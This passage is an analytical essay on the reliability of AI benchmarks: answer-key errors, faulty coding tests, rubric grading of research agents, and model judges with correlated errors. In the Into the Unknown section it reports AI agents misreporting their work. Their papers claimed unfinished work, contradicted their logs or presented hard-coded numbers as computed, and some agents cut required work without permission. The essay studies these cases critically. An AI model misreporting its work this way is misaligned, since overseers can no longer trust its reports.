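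In the third round, in October 2026, wrong answers could receive negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that 0.5 or more counted as correct. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and the open-weight system Humanize none. Siege submitted only five solutions, so 60% of them were correct. This caution would help its average score but doesn't raise its number of correct solutions. Referees scored exposition and attribution separately, and judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

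### Errors in answer keys

Most expert-made benchmarks rely on a fixed answer key instead of referees. FrontierMath's original problems, which are separate from its open problems, are unpublished questions with answers that a program can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of these problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so the 42% evidently counts all 147 that it changed or dropped.

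Errors in this sense include flaws that make a problem impossible or ambiguous to answer, as well as wrong answers. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* describes such flaws and gives an earlier estimate of 7% to 10% for the error rate. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This suggests that the errors had mostly kept models from earning points they deserved, and that the old scores were more reliable for comparing models than for measuring their ability.

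Errors can be especially common in a benchmark designed to defeat current models, such as *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), whose questions have short or multiple-choice answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only questions on chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

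The method of selection probably made this worse. The designers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a wrong key can cause a correct answer to be marked as a failure. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50/240). If the models solve 95% of the questions with correct keys, it rises to about 51%. If a share w of the submitted keys is wrong and the models solve a share s of the questions with correct keys, the final share of wrong keys is about w / [w + (1 − w)(1 − s)]. This share grows as models improve, unless somebody checks every remaining answer.

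*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an attempt to repair the whole benchmark. Its developers confirmed 668 questions as correct and revised another 1,143, leaving 689 of the 2,500 in neither group. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the repaired version. The models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions or keys, so it could help auditors choose which questions to check.

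### Tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks use tests in place of an answer key. Experts screened SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests when they built it in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 passed. In its later audit, OpenAI still found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

OpenAI examined only the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 59.4% of the tasks examined and 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not check the other 362. But o3 had solved those reliably, so their tests evidently accepted at least one solution. Those tests are more likely to accept incomplete repairs than to reject correct ones, and an audit of failures cannot find tests that are too lenient.

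In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not mention. For example, one test file imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

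OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Among these, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and software engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). In one task, the description required a single space at the start of a line, while the hidden tests required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

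The 30% estimate refers to all 731 tasks, so it is not comparable with the 59.4%. It may be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter passed received no closer review.

### Disagreement between experts

An audit replaces one expert judgement with another, and its result depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Scale AI, which helped develop Humanity's Last Exam, responded to FutureHouse with its own check and reported a disagreement rate of 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate rises to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's 29%, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question, so much of the dispute is about how to count disagreements.

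Adding reviewers makes this choice more important. If each expert has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct answer and their errors are independent, three experts will all accept it only 86% of the time (0.95³). *RMA* (2026), which tests a mathematical agent on First Proof problems, had at least three experts judge solutions from the first round. It labels a solution correct or incorrect only if all the experts agree, and inconclusive otherwise. The inconclusive label shows how much doubt remains, but anyone who needs a single benchmark score must still decide how to count those cases.

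In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers and the AI agents also disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. Tests that let incomplete repairs pass were the fault the engineers chose most often in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This difference affects how to interpret scores, because such tests raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them.

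### The ceiling on an honest score

If a share e of the answer keys is wrong, an agent that is always right matches the key only on the other questions and scores about 1 − e. If 18% of the keys are wrong, for example, a perfect agent would score about 82%, so a score of 90% would be suspicious.

If an agent's score exceeds the share of correctly keyed questions, the excess gives a minimum for how many of the key's wrong answers the agent shares. Let e be the share of questions that are wrongly keyed, a the share of correctly keyed questions that the agent gets right, and m the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer. Its score is S = (1 − e)a + em. Since a cannot exceed 1, m must be at least (S − 1 + e)/e. With e = 0.18 and S = 0.90, m is at least 0.08/0.18, or 44%. An agent would rarely produce that many specific wrong numbers or names by chance, so it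 has probably learned them from the key.

Conversely, if an agent without access to the answer key scores 95%, at most about 5% of the answers in the key can be wrong, unless the agent makes the same mistakes as the experts.

Leaks can go unnoticed in an overall score. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9%, slightly below the ceiling of 83.6% implied by 82 faulty tasks. The evidence that models had memorised repairs came from individual tasks.

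The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks, well above the apparent ceiling of 70%. The table shows the fewest broken tasks the best model could have passed, according to each review.

| | AI agents with a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with mainly lax tests | 30 | 69 |
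| Other broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Lax tests explain part of the excess, because a correct repair passes them too. But even if the model passed every task with lax tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults. It may have seen some of the repairs in training, or it may have studied the surrounding code and guessed a requirement that the description left out, as a good programmer could. We can't tell which from the excess alone.

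The inference from a high score to learned answers can fail for several other reasons:

- Auditors may have counted ambiguous questions as errors. An agent can guess the intended meaning and match the key honestly, so the 42% for FrontierMath does not imply a ceiling of 58%.
- The agent and the expert may have made the same mistake, for example because both relied on the same faulty textbook.
- On multiple-choice questions, an agent can match a wrong key by chance.
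- The audit may have covered an unrepresentative part of the benchmark. A ceiling of 41% for SWE-bench Verified, calculated from the 59.4%, would be far too low.
- The estimate of e may be imprecise. If auditors find 18 wrong keys in a random sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 88%.

When referees judge each answer, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the expected score as r = sθ + α(1 − θ), where θ is the agent's true accuracy, s is the share of correct answers that referees accept, and α is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If s is 95% and α is 10%, the referees' mistakes raise a weak agent's score from 30% to 35.5% and lower a strong agent's from 90% to 86.5%. Evaluators who know both error rates can recover the true accuracy from θ = (r − α)/(s − α), provided that s and α differ.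 They rarely know these rates for research proofs, because measuring them requires proofs already known to be right or wrong.

### Funding, ownership and audits

Expert work is expensive, and AI companies pay for some of it. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that this access includes both problems and solutions. A company with the answers could train on them or use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders would find it hard to detect either. Epoch AI discloses the arrangement and publishes a conflict-of-interest statement.

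Epoch AI developed FrontierMath: Open Problems independently and is its sole owner, but it sells access to the verifiers to help pay the mathematicians. When the full set appeared in July 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI was the only buyer. This access is less valuable than an answer key because the verifiers contain no solutions, but it lets OpenAI check as many attempts as it likes during training.

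First Proof began without outside funding, and none of its authors worked for or advised AI companies during the project. For the second round, the organisers asked for donations from the companies whose systems they were considering testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave unrestricted ones. The organisers say none of this money pays the editorial board or the directors. It covers the costs of creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees. The problem writers also promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Anonymous grading gives referees little opportunity to favour a donor, and the published reports let other mathematicians check the verdicts. Neither measure would reveal a bias in the choice of problems, though the organisers chose the problems before they decided which systems to test.

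Auditors also have interests in what their audits find. OpenAI sells models that the coding benchmarks test, so it benefits if flaws in the benchmarks explain its models' failures. FutureHouse's audit also advertised the kind of literature agent it builds, and Scale AI had a reason to defend its own benchmark. Findings that go against the auditor's interest deserve more trust. Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of its own problems, OpenAI found contamination in its own model, and even by Scale AI's figure, experts disputed almost one in five of the answers checked.

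## Grading open-ended research with rubrics

Referees agree that a proof should be correct, though they may disagree about whether a gap in it is minor. "Is this good science?" is a vaguer question, so a rubric replaces it with narrower conditions, for example that the authors ran each experiment ten times or that every number in the paper appears in a log. A model judge can check many of these conditions by reading files.

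Rubric writers can take the grading conditions from the finished paper when the research has already been done. PaperBench, for example, asks agents to replicate published machine-learning papers and grades their attempts with rubrics that the papers' authors helped write. For new research, experts have to decide in advance what a good paper would contain.

### A scientist's conditions for a follow-up paper

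For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, how they would continue their own work. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their computational papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these, and each could be published if an agent carried it out well.

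One of the original papers presents a method for choosing where an X-ray instrument should measure next, so that a few measurements are enough to reconstruct the whole picture. The follow-up is to find a strategy that reconstructs five test functions faster than two existing strategies, SMART and gSMART. The scientist also stated what a successful paper would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 expanded the scientist's answers into a task description and two rubrics, which the scientist then corrected.

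The scientists made 112 edits across the 15 problems. In the X-ray problem, the draft required an improvement on a "vast majority" of the five functions. For the strongest outcome, the final version requires a substantial speed-up on at least four. A speed-up is substantial if the new strategy matches the final error of both older ones with at most half the measurements. Some edits made the conditions easier, such as one in a machine-learning problem that made two required extensions optional. Many of the thresholds are therefore judgement calls that an equally competent scientist might have made differently.

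The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that states every condition in both rubrics. It must submit a follow-up paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments. It can search the web and has no time limit. For six of the problems, it also has a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. Whenever the agent stops, the harness restarts it and prompts it to check its own work, for up to five rounds.

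Lee and colleagues group the conditions into three gates:

- Integrity requires that the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every reported number must match an entry in the logs.
- Completeness requires all the deliverables, such as a plan with a timestamp from before the main experiments.
- Sufficiency requires the scientific result that the scientist asked for.

The integrity gate is meant to catch papers that read well but whose experiments nobody ran as described, a problem that MLR-Bench and other earlier tests of research agents had exposed. A paper counts as valid only if it meets every condition in all three gates. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that can inspect the submitted files, judges each condition four times, and the condition counts as met if at least three judgements are positive.

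### 135 papers and no valid one

Nine agents wrote one paper for each problem, which took them about 1,943 hours in total. None of the 135 papers was valid.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Completeness and sufficiency conditions met | Papers that passed integrity, of 15 | Papers that met at least 90% of the sufficiency conditions, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
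| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The integrity gate stopped 114 papers. In 90 of them, the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. In only two had the agent typed numbers into the code and presented them as computed results. Lee and colleagues describe all 114 papers as not honest, which is too strong for some of these faults. A paper can differ from its code because the agent changed the code late and failed to update the text.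 Such a paper would mislead readers whether or not the agent intended it to, so the gate should stop it, but the number of failures does not measure how often agents try to deceive.

Even more papers, 128, lacked adequate files or logs, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, included everything the task required. The agents departed from the required method in 120 papers and explained their results inadequately in 104. Fewer papers, 83, missed a scientific target. The other 52 apparently reached their targets but failed for different reasons, so a score of zero does not mean that the agents achieved nothing scientifically.

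Claude Opus 4.8's work on the X-ray problem shows how small discrepancies get into a paper. The task required ten runs of every method, each with different random choices. One comparison method measures points on a fixed grid and involves no randomness, so the agent ran it only once. The agent's own check later listed one run for the grid and ten for each of the other main methods, but the agent still wrote in its records that every main method, including the grid, had ten runs on all five functions. That statement was false, although leaving out nine identical runs did no scientific harm.

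The same agent's analysis program returned "REGRESSION" for one function, on which gSMART outperformed the new strategy. The agent reasoned that the strategy was no worse than SMART and called the result "an honest non-win". It later admitted that it had not achieved a twofold improvement on two or more functions, described its advance as real but modest, and stopped, although it had no deadline.

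Lee and colleagues looked for three such habits in 64 of the agents' transcripts. Agents accepted weak checks of their own work in 58, gave up on a known shortfall in 34, and reduced the required work without permission in 21. The six transcripts without weak checks all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 labeled the transcripts first, and three researchers then reviewed its labels and settled their disagreements by discussion. The audit includes no transcripts from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it explains the failures of the weaker agents better than those of the two strongest.

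More time did not lead to better papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours per paper and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9 hours, but GPT-5.6 Sol met far more of the conditions. Among papers by the same agent, the time spent had practically no relation to the share of conditions met.

### The effect of requiring every condition

A rule that requires every condition to be met can give even fairly good work a score of zero. If an agent meets each condition with probability p, and the conditions are independent, it meets all n with probability pⁿ. GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the completeness and sufficiency conditions. With 30 independent conditions, an agent at that level would meet all of them 0.5% of the time (0.84³⁰). To have an even chance of meeting all 30, it would need to meet each one 97.7% of the time.

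The published scores set a minimum length for the real rubrics. A gate must have at least ten conditions for a paper to meet at least 90% of them but not all. GPT-6 Astra did this at the completeness gate on seven of the 15 problems and at the sufficiency gate on four, so each of those gates has at least ten conditions.

In practice, conditions tend to be passed or failed together. An agent that loses its logs, for example, will fail several at once. Perfect papers are therefore more common than the formula predicts for a rubric of a given length. The integrity results show roughly how large a gate's effect is in practice. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity conditions, and 73% of its papers met all of them. About 14 independent conditions would give the same result (ln 0.733 / ln 0.978). The same calculation gives 13 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual lists are probably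 longer because failures cluster.

The strict rule explains only part of the poor results. If a paper needed to meet only 90% of the integrity conditions, 104 papers would fail the integrity gate instead of 114. The six agents that never passed this gate met between 54% and 67% of its conditions, and none of their papers reached 90%. Even with a 90% threshold at every gate, at most eight of the 135 papers could be valid, because only four papers by GPT-6 Astra and three by Claude Opus 5.5 reached it for sufficiency, and only one by GPT-5.6 Sol reached it for completeness.

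Requiring a paper to meet every condition makes most sense for integrity, since one invented number can invalidate the paper's conclusion. If the conditions were averaged instead, a paper with a fabricated central result and 29 correct minor details would score 97%. The rule is harder to defend for completeness, because a paper fails for a missing plan file just as it does for a missing experiment.

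The rule also removes distinctions that the scientists wanted. One problem is to find a way to train a model of the forces between atoms with less computation. The scientist gave full credit for reducing a computationally intensive calculation fivefold and partial credit for reducing it twofold or threefold, and added that such partial successes should not automatically count as failures. But a condition counts as met only if it receives the highest rating, so a threefold reduction fails the sufficiency gate.

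Nobody has written any of the 15 follow-ups, so some of the tasks may be impossible, as with unsolved mathematical problems. For example, there may be no strategy that halves the number of X-ray measurements on four of the five functions. The share of conditions each agent meets is more informative than its number of valid papers, which is zero for every agent, because the share distinguishes the agents and would show progress long before one of them produces a valid paper.

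### GPT-6 Astra as judge and contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers, including its own 15, and it ranks first. Models can score their own work too highly, so the ranking needs independent support.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the scientists' opinions. They sent each scientist three anonymous papers on the scientist's own problem, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and looked for each one in the rubrics and the judge's verdicts. All 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal matched a condition in the rubric, and the judge agreed with every one. The scientists also named 133 weaknesses they would raise as journal reviewers. The rubrics covered 125 of these, and the judge agreed on 104.

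This is good evidence that the judge notices most serious faults, but it says little about how often the judge wrongly marks a condition as unmet, because a judge that marked every condition as unmet would also have agreed with every criticism. The scientists read no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge is more lenient with its own work.

A second test measured consistency. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same decision on integrity all four times for 45 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 36. But Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual integrity conditions, giving the same rating all four times for 92.7% of them, compared with 87.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's inconsistent ratings probably fell more often on conditions that decided whether a paper passed. Because a paper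 must meet every condition to pass, a change in one rating changes the decision only if the paper meets all the others.

The consistency test also makes the headline result less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each of the 52 papers four times. One paper passed all three gates, and so counted as valid, in at least one grading but not in all four. Eleven papers passed both the integrity and completeness gates in some gradings but not others. GPT-6 Astra never passed any of the 52 papers at both of those gates. "None of 135" is therefore the majority verdict of one judge, and a different judge might have accepted a few papers.

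Favouritism could not explain why no papers were valid, since it would have helped GPT-6 Astra's own submissions pass, but it could affect the ranking. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.4 percentage points on integrity and by 3.6 on the other conditions, and slight leniency towards GPT-6 Astra could produce the smaller gap. However, the judge placed Claude Opus 5.5 above GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, so it does not appear to favour all OpenAI models. Grading all 135 papers with a judge from another company would test for favouritism better.

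### Scoring evidence instead of a target

*Into the Unknown* fixes the research direction, while *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* leaves the agent to decide what the data show, so its rubric could not include conditions about a particular result. Instead, a judge scores how well the agent supports each of its claims. A claim can earn up to 100 points from 29 items in six groups, each marked as fully met, half met or unmet. The agent earns points only for tests it ran, not for tests it suggests as future work.

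| What the items measure | Points available | Share earned by the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others can trace from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in the data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and tests of competing explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Support from independent data | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A future test that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

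The agents kept good records of their work but rarely tried to prove themselves wrong. In one chemistry task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from how a program fills in values between measurements. An agent can check this by repeating the analysis with a different method. Skipping the check loses an agent few points, because the scoring system gives traceable evidence three times as many points as controls. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on the task.

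An agent's score for a task starts as 0.60 times the points for its best claim plus 0.20 times the points for its second-best distinct claim. The agent can gain up to 10 points for the number of adequately supported claims and up to 10 for matching the source study's findings, and it can lose up to 10 for claims that its own results contradict. For example, two claims with 60 and 50 points contribute 36 + 10 = 46 points before these adjustments.

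The four agents' average scores over 40 tasks ranged from 58.4 to 60.3, with no statistically reliable difference between any two. All four used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in different harnesses (Claude Code, OpenScience, Codex CLI and DeepSeek Harness). The result suggests that these harnesses make little difference with that model, but it does not show how a stronger model would perform.

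A score of about 60 overstates the quality of the evidence. The agents' best two claims earned only 43 to 45 of a possible 80 points, and the adjustments added about 15. The number of claims can add at most 10 points, so matching the source studies must have added at least 4.7 on average. The model may have remembered those studies from training.

The total score depends as much on the weights as on the agents' work. With the developers' weights, the average claim earned 48 to 50 points out of 100. If all six groups counted equally, it would earn 35 to 38. If a claim had to meet every condition to earn any points, all four agents would score zero, because none of their 724 claims had full support from independent data. The same reports would look very different under the three methods, so the separate rates in the table are more useful than the total.

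There are reasons to treat even those rates with caution. Some tasks include only one dataset, so the agent has no independent data for testing a claim. An agent also cannot easily prove, within one continuous session, that it chose its criteria before it saw the results. The near-zero rate for independent support therefore partly reflects the benchmark's design. Each agent attempted each task only once. The judge was a compressed version of the model GLM-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, and the developers have yet to compare its verdicts with those of human experts.

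### Accurate predictions without understanding

A score can also combine a rubric with measurements that need no judge. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 problems from six sciences, each of which begins with observations that experts found puzzling. In one, the agent must work out how the ice in an Antarctic ice shelf flows. For each problem, the agent has four hours to experiment, usually in a simulator. It then submits an explanation of the underlying mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it and a record of its experiments.

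The evaluators measure predictive accuracy by running the program on data the agent has not seen. Model judges then answer yes-or-no questions, 306 in all and about 12 per problem, about whether scientific insights follow from the mechanism. The nine questions for the ice-shelf problem cover topics such as why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched. The judges also check basic constraints, assumptions that any sensible mechanism in the field must satisfy. A mechanism that violates any of them receives a combined score of zero for the problem, however accurate its predictions are.

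Seven agents took the test. The table shows the three best agents and a human reference, the best explanation scientists have found for each problem.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered yes | Problems with a violated constraint, of 26 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 | 27.3% |
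| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 | 63.7% |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists but gained much less insight. Geng and colleagues write in their summary that agents surpass human scientists in prediction, but none of the seven agents did on average. The combined score alone doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra differ. They have the same predictive accuracy and similar combined scores, but Claude Fable 5.1's mechanisms yielded more insights and GPT-6 Astra's violated constraints on fewer problems.

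The agents score below the human reference of 69.7% on insight, but the comparison favours the humans. Part of the human score reflects how the test was made, because the insight questions draw partly on what the scientists had already learned from their own mechanisms. The scientists also had no four-hour limit. However, the agents may get credit for insights they never noticed. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are allowed to run further experiments to decide whether an insight follows from a mechanism, so they could derive the insight themselves.

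The agents could search the web, but the evaluators blocked the publications each problem was based on. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that these publications may still have been in the models' training data.

### Results that the rubric's author did not foresee

Someone who writes a rubric before the research exists can reward only the kinds of success they have imagined. Suppose an agent working on the X-ray problem proved that no strategy could halve the number of measurements on two of the five functions. The scientist might value this proof more than a faster strategy, but the paper would still fail the sufficiency gate because the rubric requires the speed-up.

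Some rubrics allow a wider range of answers. About half of the problems in *Into the Unknown* have no performance record to beat. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and a well-supported answer could be high or low. But an agent that discovered something important about a different question would get no credit for it. In *EurekaBench*, an insight outside the 306 questions would also get no credit unless it improved the agent's predictions.

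*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* can credit any well-supported claim, including a finding that an expected effect is absent. But its rubric items measure how well a claim is supported, not how important it is. A minor fact with thorough controls can score higher than a surprising discovery with weaker ones, although scientists might think the discovery more worth pursuing. The novelty points do little to correct this, since they reward claims that are absent from earlier literature, whether or not anyone would care about them.

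The scientists who commented on the papers in Lee and colleagues' test also saw faults that the rubrics missed. When asked whether the papers came close to the scientific quality and impact of their own, they made 73 criticisms. The rubrics covered 55 of these, and the judge agreed on 35. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. The judge had rated that paper highly on this point because it compared its method with several others. Checking whether a paper cites and compares earlier work is easy, but it is a poor way to judge whether the argument makes sense.

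Experts can instead judge the finished work without a fixed list. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' authors assessed the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

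These authors could credit good ideas they had not expected, so their verdicts did not result from a rigid rubric. They also knew their subjects well enough to notice weak arguments. However, two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Authors who have already answered a question may also prefer their own approach, and without conditions set in advance, others will find it harder to check whether they applied a fair standard.

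Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which scientists read the agents' papers and the researchers turn any new weaknesses the scientists notice into further conditions. This would help a model judge catch more faults but not recognise unexpected merits, because the new conditions would come only from criticisms. An expert would still have to read a paper to credit an unforeseen result. That is practical for two papers, but it would take a lot of expert time for the 135 that the model judge graded in about 63 hours.

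## Using models to judge answers without a key

When nobody has answered a question, a model judge may have only the question and a proposed answer, without a rubric listing what to look for. Nie and colleagues built UQ, their benchmark of unanswered Stack Exchange questions, around such judges and measured how often the judges were wrong.

### From three million questions to 500

The researchers began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. A program discarded any question that was less than two years old, had few views or votes, or had any answer, even a poor one. It also discarded questions with "why" in the title, which often have no single correct answer. This left 33,916 questions.

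The next round of filtering used language models. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and o4-mini then assessed the question and the attempt three times. A question stayed in the set only if o4-mini rated it clear, answerable in principle and objective all three times. O4-mini's average estimates also had to be at most 40% for the chance that GPT-4o's answer was right, and at most 70% for the chance that an expert could solve the question. This left 7,685 questions. Because the percentages are a model's estimates, some of the discarded questions may have been hard ones that GPT-4o only seemed to have answered correctly.

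People chose the final 500 questions. For several large sites they took the questions with the most votes, including 200 from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. Most of the set is therefore mathematics, though 35 questions come from a site about science fiction and fantasy. An old, popular question is likely to be hard, but not guaranteed to be. During their analysis the researchers solved one of the 500, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

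### Three stages of checking

The standard UQ validator uses OpenAI's model o3 and has three stages:

- Cycle consistency: o3 infers from the answer what the question must have been, and compares this with the real question.
- Facts and logic: o3 looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
- Correctness: o3 decides whether the answer is accurate and complete.

At each stage o3 judges the answer three times, and one unfavourable judgement is enough to reject it. The cycle check can catch an answer that doesn't address the question, but it passes a wrong answer that does. The other two stages depend on o3's knowledge and reasoning ability.

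Nie and colleagues compared this validator with simpler ones, such as a single request to judge the answer or a majority vote over five judgements. They needed known answers for the comparison, so they took 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and had five models answer 100 each. The validators did not see the answer key. The published rates imply that about 65 of the 500 answers, or 13%, were right. They also imply the false-acceptance rates in the table.

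| Validator | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right (precision) | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request | 91% | 89% | 13.3% | 22% |
| o3, simple request | 78% | 45% | 20.7% | 58% |
| o3, majority of five | 57% | 24% | 25.9% | 73% |
| o3, all five | 14% | 6% | 26.5% | 84% |
| o3, three stages | 34% | 11% | 31.0% | 82% |
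| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages each | 25% | 6% | 40.0% | 85% |
| Reject every answer | 0% | 0% | none accepted | 87% |

A program that rejects every answer would give more correct verdicts than any of the validators, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when most answers are wrong. The better validators are still useful because they accept right answers three or four times as often as wrong ones. Claude with the simple request accepted both at nearly the same rate, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since audits have found errors in Humanity's Last Exam.

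To see whether these results transfer, the researchers tried the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers and found similar patterns of accuracy. But 30 questions are too few to measure precision well. Because all of them had already been answered, the comparison also does not test the assumption that a validator makes the same errors on unsolved questions.

### Right answers among many wrong ones

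Suppose 2% of answers are right, and a much better validator accepts 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 16 right ones and 98 wrong ones, so only 14% of the accepted answers are right.

This validator is 8 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one (0.80/0.10). For half of the accepted answers to be right, it would have to be 49 times as likely, because wrong answers outnumber right ones 980 to 20.

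Stricter voting can achieve this if the judgements are independent. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 answers under different rules.

| Rule | Right answers accepted, of 20 | Wrong answers accepted, of 980 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 17.9 | 27.4 | 40% |
| All three, independent errors | 10.2 | 1.0 | 91% |
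| All three, some false acceptances shared | 10.2 | 49.1 | 17% |

In the last row, 49 of the wrong answers are so convincing that every judge accepts them. The other false acceptances are independent across judges, and each judge alone still accepts 98 wrong answers. Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all the independent mistakes but none of the 49, and it also rejects almost half of the right answers. With more judges, a unanimous vote would reject more right answers and still accept the 49.

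The o3 results resemble the last row. When Nie and colleagues required all five judgements to be favourable instead of a majority, o3 accepted 9 right answers instead of 37, but precision hardly changed. A single judgement with the same prompt accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong answers. If the five judgements were independent, all five would accept about 0.1% of the wrong answers (0.25⁵), but o3 accepted 6%, because asking the same model again mostly repeats its mistakes. Raising the number of judgements per stage from three to five lowered the three-stage validator's precision from 31% to 26%.

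### Judges that share errors

Evaluators often hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this by giving nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asking them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

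Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as k / [1 + (k − 1)φ], where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 provide 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number of effective votes above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

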